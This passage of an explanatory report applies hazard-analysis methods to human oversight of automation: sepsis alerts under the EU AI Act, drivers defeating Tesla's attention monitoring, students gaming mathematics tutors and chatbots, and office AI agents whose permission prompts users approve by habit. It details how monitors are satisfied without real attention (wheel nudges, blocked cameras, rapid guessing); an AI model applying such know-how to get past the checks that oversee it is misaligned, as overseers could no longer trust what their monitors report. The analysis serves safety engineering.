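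An analyst can partly represent the problem by adding a task for an outage: "assess the infants while the alert is unavailable". *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes a similar test of whether trainees' performance persists once the guidance is removed. Participants tested before launch will probably pass because they still have the skills they trained with, so the manufacturer or hospital would have to repeat the test after a year of use and compare the results with a baseline.

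For the sepsis system, the hospital can collect that baseline in shadow mode, by recording how early physicians suspect sepsis while the model runs silently. After launch, the alerts influence every physician's judgement to some extent, and it would be hard to justify withholding alerts about preterm infants to test what physicians can still do alone. The hospital could test physicians on simulated cases instead, provided that it had used the same cases before launch. An STPA that listed "physicians can no longer recognise sepsis without the alert" as a hazard would have given the team a reason to collect the baseline before launch.

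### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions, as a sepsis alert does.

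These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers, so it probably applies to AI in medical devices.

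Awareness alone seems a weak safeguard. The clinicians in the chest X-ray study knew the system was unreliable and followed it anyway. A provider might claim to have met this part of Article 14 by adding a warning about automation bias to the manual, but a test with wrong alerts would be much better evidence that physicians can resist them. Article 14 concerns what overseers understand about the system and can do with it, and does not address whether they keep their own clinical skills. Monitoring over a device's lifetime is better suited to checking that. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical-device regulators, treats human oversight as a concept for the whole life cycle and includes separate steps for monitoring and for evaluating real-world performance.

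The power to disregard an output may be more useful than the clause on awareness, because it bears on the hospital rule that turned the sepsis alert into a controller. Even if a provider built an override into the software, physicians might not use it if the hospital required them to act on every alarm. The provider's analysis therefore has to cover the hospital's policy as well as the override, and a good starting point is the version of the control diagram in which physicians must act on the alert.

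## Driver assistance and the defeat of attention monitoring

The physician who orders a blood culture only to avoid a form was a hypothetical case of gaming, but there are recorded cases in cars with partial driving automation. Software in these cars steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over. Because drivers' attention tends to drift, the car also monitors the driver, and some drivers have learned to pass the monitor's checks without paying attention.

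Engineers call such systems Level 2, on a scale of driving automation from the standards body SAE International. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead.

### How a car checks for attention

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no system on the market can detect what a driver is thinking. The car has to infer attention from behaviour. To monitor the driver's hands, a torque sensor measures turning force on the steering wheel and a capacitive sensor registers touch. A camera facing the driver can track the head or eyes to indicate where the driver is looking.

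If the sensor does not register what it should, the car issues reminders that become harder to ignore. The 2020 Tesla Model 3s that Mueller and colleagues studied relied on torque alone and had four phases:

| Phase | Reminder |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a request to turn the wheel slightly, and a flashing blue light |
| 2 | The icon turns red, the light flashes faster, and one short tone sounds |
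| 3 | Two short tones sound |
| 4 | A large red icon appears with a continuous tone, the car slows down, and the driver loses Autosteer for the rest of the trip |

Designers often make the first reminders gentle to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving, but this gives drivers a period in which they can ignore the reminders without consequence. Regular users find the early reminders only mildly annoying but strongly dislike being locked out, so they have a reason to learn how long they can ignore the reminders before a lockout.

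### Two ways to satisfy the monitor

AgriNews (2023) reports that some drivers found Tesla's steering-wheel monitoring easy to fool. Drivers can also interfere with camera monitoring by blocking the lens or hiding their eyes from it. *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*, a survey of people who use three driver-assistance systems, found that some drivers tried to get around the safeguards, although most considered them helpful and felt safer with them.

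Other drivers respond to the reminder as required, then go back to their phones. This takes no equipment, and the car records a prompt response. Both behaviours are gaming. Students do something similar when they click through a tutoring program's hints to reach the answer.

Weak monitoring was common across the industry in March 2024, when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, rated 14 driver-assistance systems. Only one earned an overall rating of "acceptable" (Krisher, 2024, *Tesla rated ‘poor’ in automated driving safety test*).

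### The Autopilot investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. By June 2022 it had found that in many crashes drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the collision. Fortune (2022) reports that where video was available, the emergency vehicles should have been visible for an average of eight seconds.

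NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489, for example because data were missing or another vehicle was at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road on a slippery surface | 145 |
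| The Tesla left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off Autosteer | 111 |

The first group included 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. In one, a Tesla travelling at highway speed in Virginia struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard would have been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of them, it would have been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those 59, for more than ten. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

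NHTSA found that drivers crashed despite meeting Tesla's monitoring criteria. This is good evidence that passing the check did not guarantee attention. It does not show how many drivers were deliberately defeating the check, because a driver who nudges the wheel to satisfy it and one who daydreams with a hand on the wheel can leave the same log.

The counts also do not provide a crash rate, because Tesla mostly received automatic reports of crashes in which airbags or similar devices deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes that US police record. NHTSA therefore relied on the circumstances of the crashes and a comparison with other makers' systems. It concluded that Tesla was an outlier because it combined weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use very freely. For example, when a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched itself off, whereas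 the other systems NHTSA tested allowed the adjustment and then resumed. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

### The recall and the inquiry into the remedy

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles on 12 December 2023. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) acknowledges that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances, but adds that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that, depending on the car's hardware, made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and added checks for use away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show sustained responsibility would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

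On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the remedy worked, after finding 20 crashes of the same three types in updated cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. The drivers who most want to avoid supervision seem least likely to use an optional safeguard.

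In NHTSA's preliminary tests, investigators could not find a difference between the attention warnings before and after the update, according to the Associated Press (2024). PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports more narrowly that they found no difference in when the warnings began while the camera was obscured. The test therefore does not show whether the update improved warnings when the camera had a clear view. NHTSA also asked Tesla how it had used the science of human behaviour in designing Autopilot.

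By 28 January 2026, Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers became more attentive. As of October 2026, it is unclear whether NHTSA has reached a conclusion about the remedy.

In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary about 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the safeguards with the camera obstructed, much the same condition the agency had tested in 2024. Online videos are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. NHTSA has two further investigations into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system,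 which also requires an attentive driver. One concerns poor visibility and the other traffic violations.

### What drivers learn in a month

Crash investigators see how drivers behaved around the time of a crash but know little about how their habits formed. IIHS worked with MIT on two field studies to observe those habits.

Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people who each drove a Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders. Cameras recorded their hands, gaze and other activities, which the researchers coded from ten seconds before each series of reminders to ten seconds after it.

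| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stopped at phase 1, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The rate of first-phase reminders rose by 26% (95% confidence interval 15% to 38%), and the rate of escalation fell by 64% (23% to 83%). Around the first-phase reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between weeks 1 and 4. The shares of time spent looking off the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after the reminder ended.

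Camera footage showed that, over the month, drivers became less engaged around the reminders and better at stopping them early. Mueller and colleagues describe this as learning to find "windows of opportunity" for other activities. A manufacturer that tracked only escalated warnings and lockouts would see a large improvement over the same period.

The reminders also drew drivers' eyes from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-phase reminder but 56% during it, because they looked at the central display, where the icon appeared. In about half of these cases, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was apparently not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. With frequent false alarms like these, a conscientious driver could learn to nudge the wheel automatically, much as an office worker might approve an AI assistant's prompts out of habit.

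The study had only 14 drivers, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The drivers were getting used to the car as well as to Autopilot. Gaze data were missing for about a third of the first-phase reminders, often because of darkness or sunglasses. The researchers did not measure attention over whole trips, so the results do not establish that drivers were less attentive overall. The results also do not show whether the change made a crash more likely. Frequent short lapses may be safer than a few long ones, up to a point. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Mueller says escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour, but better safeguards are needed to turn the change into more attentive driving.

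The other study suggests that the problem extends beyond Tesla. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) gave 29 people a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system also checked torque on the wheel. Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by version. Drivers in all three groups were more likely to eat, groom themselves or handle electronics with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which had escalating warnings, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

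The study weakens the idea that adding escalation is enough to keep drivers attentive, but it does not show that the new warnings made the third group worse. The researchers had recruited those drivers for their highway mileage, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation.

### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

ISO 21448, the international road-vehicle standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that can arise when nothing has broken. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 requires a manufacturer to consider situations that a function cannot handle, such as an obstacle its cameras do not recognise. The manufacturer must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use it did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour.

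The manufacturer of a driver-assistance function analyzes misuse alongside the function's technical limits. It specifies what the function should do and where, identifies hazardous events, and looks for the conditions that could cause them. If the risk is unacceptable, it changes the design or restricts the function, then tests the result. After release, it has to watch for hazards that it missed.

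The standard distinguishes direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse can itself trigger hazardous behaviour, for example when a driver uses Autosteer on a road too slippery for it. Indirect misuse makes a hazardous event harder to control or its consequences worse. A driver looking at a phone is not ready to brake if Autopilot overlooks a stopped truck, even though the phone use did not cause Autopilot to overlook it.

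ISO 21448 generally does not cover deliberate tampering with a system. It may therefore exclude a driver who blocks the camera, but analysts have a clear reason to include the drivers in the IIHS study, who altered nothing and gave responses that the car accepted. Analysts still have to predict what such drivers will do, and a forecast based on the study drivers' first week would have missed the later increase in hands-free time.

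### Two rows in an FMEA

An FMEA makes the difference between a sensor's failure and a driver's adaptation clearer. Here are two rows for the function "make sure the driver is watching the road", with the columns listed vertically. The scores are invented.

| Column | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Sensor fails to detect inattention | Driver satisfies the sensor while inattentive |
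| Effect | No reminder appears, and the driver brakes too late | The reminder stops, and the driver brakes too late |
| Cause | The weight of a resting hand registers as steering | The driver has learned when reminders appear and how to end them |
| Control | Tests in which drivers look away on instruction | Escalating reminders |
| Severity | 10 | 10 |
| Occurrence | 4 | 2 in the first week, 7 after a month |
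| Detection | 5 | 9 |
| Risk priority number | 200 | 180 in the first week, 630 after a month |

An engineer can derive the first row from the sensor alone, by comparing what it measures with the information the car needs. In the second row, the sensor correctly registers a movement of the wheel, and the software correctly cancels the reminder. As with the pump alert, this would count as a success if the function were worded more narrowly, such as "remind the driver to hold the wheel". Even with the broader function, an analyst who assumes that drivers always respond to reminders in the same way will consider only whether the driver notices and obeys. To write the second row, the analyst has to imagine how the same driver will respond to the hundredth reminder after learning what the first 99 led to.

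A driver could also set out to fool the sensor on the first day. That driver has still learned how the monitor works, perhaps from someone else's video, so the analyst should make the same assumption.

The second row also departs from ordinary FMEA practice by having two occurrence scores instead of one. A team that scored only the first week would rank this row below the sensor fault, but after a month the row's score would be three times as high. The detection score is 9 because a driver who nudges the wheel and returns to a phone produces a log that looks like an attentive driver's.

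STPA leads more directly to the second row. The monitor is a controller that acts on the driver and uses torque as feedback about attention. The analyst has to explain how that feedback could mislead it. In Harrington's extension of the method, the driver also has a current goal, which here might be to finish a message without losing Autosteer. The analyst would still need evidence about how quickly drivers learn. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Atwood, Guo and Blanco in which people developed a sense of the reminders' timing after fairly brief exposure. Tesla could therefore have identified this problem before releasing its 2021 and 2022 software, which still relied on torque in the cars Mueller and colleagues studied.

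A camera that follows the driver's gaze improves on monitoring that a nudge of the wheel can satisfy, but it does not fully solve the problem. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to monitor them. In March 2026, the NTSB (2026) concluded that drivers' overreliance on BlueCruise had contributed to two fatal crashes with stationary vehicles in 2024. Shepardson reports that the NTSB found Ford's monitoring did not effectively address distraction and disengagement. Drivers who trust the car have no need to trick its monitoring, and the NTSB identified overreliance, not gaming, as a factor in the crashes.

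Another approach is to give the driver more to do by using systems that stay on when the driver makes small steering adjustments. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers of cars with such systems were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. These are drivers' predictions of their own behavior, which still need to be tested on the road. But steering is harder to fake than a response to a reminder, because it is part of the driving that reminders are meant to keep drivers focused on.

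### Who is responsible for a warned driver

Tesla states in its recall filing that the driver, as the operator of the vehicle, is responsible for its movement and must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, stay attentive, and intervene when necessary. According to ArcaMax, Ford likewise says that the driver is always responsible for operating the vehicle safely.

There is a reasonable case for holding the driver responsible. The driver chose to switch the system on, received repeated warnings, and was the only person able to brake. No monitor can stop everyone who is determined to defeat it. If drivers believed that the manufacturer would take the blame, some might pay even less attention. The case is strongest against someone who deliberately deceives a sensor, since that person knows what the safeguard is for.

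NHTSA replied in 2022 that a driver's misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect". In 2024 it went further, describing the misuse as foreseeable and the crashes as avoidable. A driver may be at fault for looking at a phone, and the manufacturer may also be at fault for a design that predictably encourages it. The comparison with other makers supports NHTSA because it shows that Tesla had practical alternatives. Tesla can fairly object that NHTSA lacked a reliable crash rate, but that bears more on the size of the risk than on whether Tesla could have foreseen it.

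For a hazard analyst, a warning is a control whose effectiveness needs testing, like the pilot's response in Boeing's assessment. Assigning responsibility to the driver does not lower the occurrence score or protect other people on the road. In the San Antonio BlueCruise crash, the Ford's driver had minor injuries, but the crash killed the driver of the stationary Honda, who had received no warning about how to use BlueCruise.

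## Mathematics tutors and students who game them

Students found ways around the checks in teaching software long before drivers found ways around reminders in cars. The best-studied examples come from cognitive tutors, which are programs that students use alone to solve mathematics problems. The tutor marks each step and gives hints on request. The first hint explains the idea, later ones are more specific, and the last one usually gives the answer. A student who keeps clicking can reach the answer without reading the earlier hints.

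*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) defined "gaming the system" as obtaining correct answers and advancing through the curriculum by systematically exploiting regularities in the software's feedback and help. One form is rapid guessing, such as entering 1, 2, 3, 4 until the tutor accepts a number. The paper distinguished gaming from cheating because a student who games uses a loophole without breaking a rule.

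In research on educational software, the concept dates from that year, but the behaviour is older. *Gaming the System*, a later retrospective by Baker, traces the behaviour to a 1973 report on lessons delivered by teletype. Researchers had since named particular tricks, such as "hint abuse", and a high-school student had called the whole phenomenon "sleazing". Baker held a contest for a better term, which Desney Tan won.

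### How common it was, and who did it

Baker and colleagues watched 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, during two lessons on scatterplots. An observer watched one student out of the corner of an eye for 20 seconds, then moved to the next in an order fixed before class. The 563 observations fell into six categories, including work, off-task conversation and gaming the tutor.

Observers saw 24% of the students game the tutor at least once. Gaming took up 3% of the time, compared with 11% for off-task conversation, but it was the only off-task behaviour that correlated significantly with post-test scores (r = −0.38). The correlation remained after the researchers controlled for prior knowledge and general achievement.

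| Students | Number | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed in more than 10% of observations | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, with similarly low scores before | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| All those never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The comparison between the first two rows is the fairest, but it includes only eight frequent gamers, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Baker and colleagues also could not tell why these students gamed. Some may have cared more about finishing than learning, while others may have given up on the steps they found hardest. In either case, preventing the clicking might not help them learn more.

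The class average rose from 40% to 71%, so a school that looked only at the average would have been pleased with the tutor. *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) reports that in later studies of other systems, between 10% and 40% of students gamed at least some of the time.

### What happened when designers added barriers

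Designers first tried to make gaming harder by releasing help in stages, leaving out the final hint that gave the answer, or making students wait before asking for another hint. Baker and colleagues warned in 2004 that this could start an "arms race". In 2008 they reported that the barriers made help less useful to students who did not game, and that the gamers found new ways around them. A delay might fail because a student can wait ten seconds and click again without thinking about the problem. It also holds up a classmate who has read the hint and needs another.

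Many tutors also had a mastery rule that let students advance only after they got steps right on the first try. But the tutors eventually ran out of new problems and repeated old ones, and teachers sometimes moved students on so they would not fall too far behind. A patient student could therefore advance without learning.

Some later tutors detected gaming from the software's logs and responded by telling the student, showing the pattern to the teacher, or setting extra exercises on the material the student had skipped. These measures reduced gaming, and some helped the gamers learn more, but the trials lasted only about a week. Baker and colleagues thought it quite possible that students would learn to defeat these measures too. In 2004 they had also suggested an "effort meter" that teachers could use in grading, but recognised that it might reward students for merely "persuading the software"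 that they were trying.

A usability test might have missed all this. Baker recalls a colleague who told students in her laboratory to stop gaming, and they did, but students in classrooms typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away. Logs from real lessons were more informative, and Baker's group compared 79 features of tutor lessons to see which went with more gaming. One was a lack of the extra text that writers generally add to make problems more interesting, according to LearnLab's *Baker - Closing the Loop*. So by 2009, a designer could partly predict which lessons students would game most.

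### The experiment in Turkey

A chatbot can give the whole answer at the first request, so students don't need to click through hints. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students that tested how this affects learning. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

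The experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions, covering roughly 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, then students solved practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

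Only the practice period differed between classes, which the researchers assigned to three groups:

- **Control.** Students had their textbook and notes.
- **GPT Base.** Students also had a laptop with a chat interface much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its instructions were to tutor the student through the problem and follow the student's requests.
- **GPT Tutor.** The interface and model were the same, but the instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes, which teachers had written. They told the model to give hints and never the full solution, and to withhold help until students had shown their own work and explained where they were stuck.

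The results below are average scores out of 1. Those for the AI groups add the estimated effect to the control group's average.

| Group | Practice, with AI where available | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores, though the standard error is compatible with anything from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%.

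The students did not notice the harm. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse than the control group. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, although they had not. A satisfaction survey would therefore have favoured both tools.

Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the lower exam scores. GPT Base might have taught students wrong methods, since it answered correctly only 51% of the time in the researchers' tests. Or students might have used it as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. The evidence favours the second explanation. On problems where GPT Base often used faulty logic, students' practice scores fell, but their scores on the matching exam problems did not fall significantly. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as faulty logic did, although students who were checking the solutions should have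 caught more of the arithmetic errors. Students' most common type of request was for the answer.

The control group had no laptops, so the comparison with GPT Base may partly reflect distraction from the device. However, students with GPT Tutor also had laptops, and they outscored the GPT Base group on the exam by 0.028 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.052), so the design of the tool seems to have mattered. The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment could not measure what students remembered weeks later.

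### Trials that conflict

An ordinary chatbot does not always reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool, and the researchers provided ChatGPT without safeguards. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's average of 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays without AI.

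The difference in tasks may explain much of the conflict with the Turkish result. A mathematics exercise has a short answer that a student can copy, whereas the Middlebury students knew they had to learn a subject and take a test on it. In their ChatGPT logs, 56% of the students with access asked for explanations of concepts and 29% asked for drafts. The gains faded among students who mainly had ChatGPT write for them, which fits the "crutch" explanation. But these students were only 9% of the AI users, perhaps seven people, and they chose how to use the tool, so they may have differed from the others in many ways.

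Other experiments had results closer to those of the Turkish one. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved performance in mathematics and reading but reduced persistence and performance on later tasks without AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI to learn a new programming library scored substantially worse on an unaided test.

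Tutors built for teaching have done better:

- Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with active-learning classes in undergraduate physics. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial, in which the tutor produced larger immediate gains and worked from structured content with teaching guidance built in. KQED reports that the students, fewer than 200 at Harvard, learned more than twice as much in less time.
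- Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, studied 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Pupils with an AI mathematics tutor did at least as well as those with human tutors. However, a human expert checked every AI message before sending it and left 76.4% of them almost or entirely unchanged.
- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports trials of an AI platform in GCSE science, which English pupils usually study to age 16. Pupils assigned to the platform scored 13.95 marks on the later test, against 11.39 for those who revised as usual. Nearly a third of the pupils dropped out before that test, and more of them left the control group, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

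None of these three trials gave pupils an unrestricted chatbot, and the physics and UK mathematics trials compared AI with other teaching rather than with unaided study. The trials provide evidence for carefully designed tutoring software, but little reason to expect similar results from a chatbot that answers every request.

### An FMEA of the answer function

Suppose the Turkish school had done an FMEA of GPT Base, defining its function as "help the student with the current problem". The scores below are invented, but the occurrence score for wrong answers reflects the measured error rate of about half.

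| Failure mode | Effect | Severity × occurrence × detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | Student stays stuck | 4 × 2 × 1 | 8 |
| Explanation too hard to follow | Student has to ask again | 3 × 4 × 4 | 48 |
| Wrong answer | Student copies it and loses marks | 5 × 9 × 6 | 270 |

The team would first address the model's wrong answers. If it gave the model the teachers' solutions, the occurrence rating might fall to 1 and the RPN to 30. Every row would then be well under a cut-off of 100, but a student could copy a correct answer to every problem. The fix would raise practice scores but probably not exam scores, because the model's errors were not the main reason students did worse on the exam.

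The loss also occurs after the student has stopped using the tool. A driver who defeats attention monitoring may crash on the same trip, but a student who copies answers gets good practice marks and does badly later. Practice marks are a poor control because they rise when students copy. To see the problem, the school has to measure how students perform without AI, as with the endoscopists in Poland.

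As with the pump alert and the attention monitor, the failure modes the team identifies depend largely on how it words the function. If the function is "help the student learn to solve this kind of problem", the team could list "student receives the correct answer without trying" as a failure mode and a lower exam score as its effect.

### "Student's own attempt" as a HAZOP parameter

A team doing a HAZOP of the chat interface would probably start with parameters of the reply, such as its accuracy, length and speed. With these, it would find much the same faults as in the FMEA. It would find different ones if it added a parameter for what the student does before receiving help. The intention for that parameter is that the student works on the problem, gets stuck at some step and then asks about that step.

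| Guide word | Deviation in the student's own attempt | Evidence from earlier tutors or GPT Base |
|---|---|---|
| No | Student asks for the answer straight away | Cognitive tutors and GPT Base |
| Part of | Student does the easy steps and leaves the hard one to the tool | Students gamed cognitive tutors on steps they found difficult |
| Other than | Student enters guesses until the tool accepts one | Cognitive tutors |
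| Late | Student writes out the working after seeing the solution | None in these studies |
| More | Student struggles for the whole session without asking for help | None in these studies |

The problem in the "no" row is specific enough for a designer to act on, for instance by making the tool ask for the student's working before it helps. The "more" row is a useful warning against making help too hard to get.

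Choosing the parameter is the hard part. In a chemical plant, an engineer can read flow and temperature off a drawing of the pipes, but no diagram of a chat interface shows the student's attempt, because it takes place on paper or in the student's head. The analyst has to know that people learn mathematics largely by attempting it, and that some students will skip the attempt if the software lets them. Teachers know both, and research on gaming had documented the second for decades before 2023. A HAZOP team with a mathematics teacher could therefore have identified the hazard before the experiment, while a team of only software engineers could easily have missed it by concentrating on parameters such as response time.

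No guide word would have told the team how much students would lose. That took the exam and a control group.

### How far GPT Tutor designed out the hazard

GPT Tutor is reasonably good evidence that designers can prevent a harm they foresee. It used the same model and screen as GPT Base, but the fall in exam scores largely disappeared. Students also came to use it better over the four sessions, sending more messages and more often trying the problem or asking for help, while GPT Base users kept asking for answers.

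GPT Tutor's safeguards removed a harm. As *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* also stresses, this result does not mean that they improved unaided learning. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in several ways, including correct solutions, notes on common mistakes, staged hints and the request for students' work, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of requiring an attempt.

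The safeguards also left room for guessing. GPT Tutor was instructed to tell students whether a proposed answer was right, and to ask for an explanation if they gave the right answer without guidance, but a student could still submit guesses until it confirmed one. By the fourth session, attempted answers were the most common opening message to GPT Tutor, at 24%. Bastani and colleagues count these messages as real engagement, and many probably were. But a bare number looks the same whether a student calculated it or guessed it, so some may have been guesses, as when students entered 1, 2, 3, 4 in older interfaces.

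Asking students for an attempt may also be hardest on those who most need help. All the frequent gamers in the 2004 study knew little about the topic beforehand. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung points out that learners often don't know what to ask. A student who cannot say where they are stuck might type something just to get past the request. The newer tutor Chung works on with Hamsa Bastani uses signals from students' behaviour to personalise its support, so it depends less on students asking the right question.

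Most importantly, the students with GPT Tutor had no easy alternative, because a teacher and a member of staff made sure nobody opened another website. At home, a student who dislikes being asked for working can paste the problem into an ordinary chatbot, and GPT Tutor's log would show only a short session or none. An STPA that included the teacher and the other chatbots in its control structure would make it easier to see that the safeguards depend on students having no easy alternative. To find out whether the safeguards still work when students have one, researchers would have to let them take GPT Tutor home for a term, leave their other tools available, and hold the exam some weeks later.

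## Work assistants: checking answers and approving actions

A school can test what students have learned with an exam that doesn't allow AI, but an employer rarely has an equivalent. An office worker who copies a wrong date from an AI assistant may not discover the mistake for months, and until then the document looks correct. Many assistants are now also agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps by running commands, changing files or sending messages. Their users have to approve actions as well as check answers.

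*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses "overreliance" for both accepting incorrect output and inappropriately delegating decisions. It treats overreliance as behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so a worker who distrusts the assistant but copies its wrong answer to meet a deadline still over-relies on it. This definition suits hazard analysis because users' actions are easier to list in a worksheet than their attitudes.

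### A worksheet for an office assistant

Suppose a firm gives its purchasing staff an assistant that answers questions about supplier contracts. Each answer has citations linking to the contracts, a disclaimer that AI can make mistakes, and a copy button. The assistant can also change files and email suppliers, but first it shows a permission prompt with buttons for "approve", "deny" and "always allow". The firm and the scores below are invented. The last column separates rows that assume the user will check from rows that reveal overreliance.

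| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Control | S × O × D | User's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Gives the wrong notice period | Firm misses the date for cancelling a contract | User compares the answer with the contract | 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 | Assumed |
| Citation | Opens a contract that does not support the answer | User has no evidence for the answer | User reads the cited clause | 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 | Assumed |
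| Disclaimer | Does not appear | New user thinks that answers are always right | Screen test before release | 4 × 1 × 2 = 8 | Assumed to follow from the warning |
| Copy button | Leaves out the citations | Colleagues cannot trace the answer | User checks before copying | 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 | Assumed |
| Permission prompt | Shows a command but not the files it would delete | Firm loses contracts | User works out what the command does | 8 × 4 × 4 = 128 | Assumed |
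| Approve button | Does not respond | Work stops | User clicks again | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 | Irrelevant |
| Copy button | User copies a wrong answer without checking it | Firm misses the date for cancelling a contract | None | 6 × 5 × 9 = 270 | Overreliance revealed |
| Approve button | User approves a harmful action without reading the prompt | Firm loses contracts | None | 8 × 3 × 9 = 216 | Overreliance revealed |

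An engineer can write the first six rows by examining each component in turn. For the last two, the team has to consider how a button that works correctly can contribute to a failure, which few people would do unprompted.

The last two rows also contradict earlier ones. The first row has a detection score of 4 because the user compares the answer with the contract, while the row for copying without a check has a 9 because the user doesn't. The two scores can't both be right about the same user, but FMEA doesn't require the team to reconcile them. Four of the detection scores also depend on staff's habit of checking. If staff stop, all four scores become wrong at once, although the team scored each row as a separate problem.

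As with the mathematics tutor, a HAZOP reveals more if the team also chooses parameters for what the user does:

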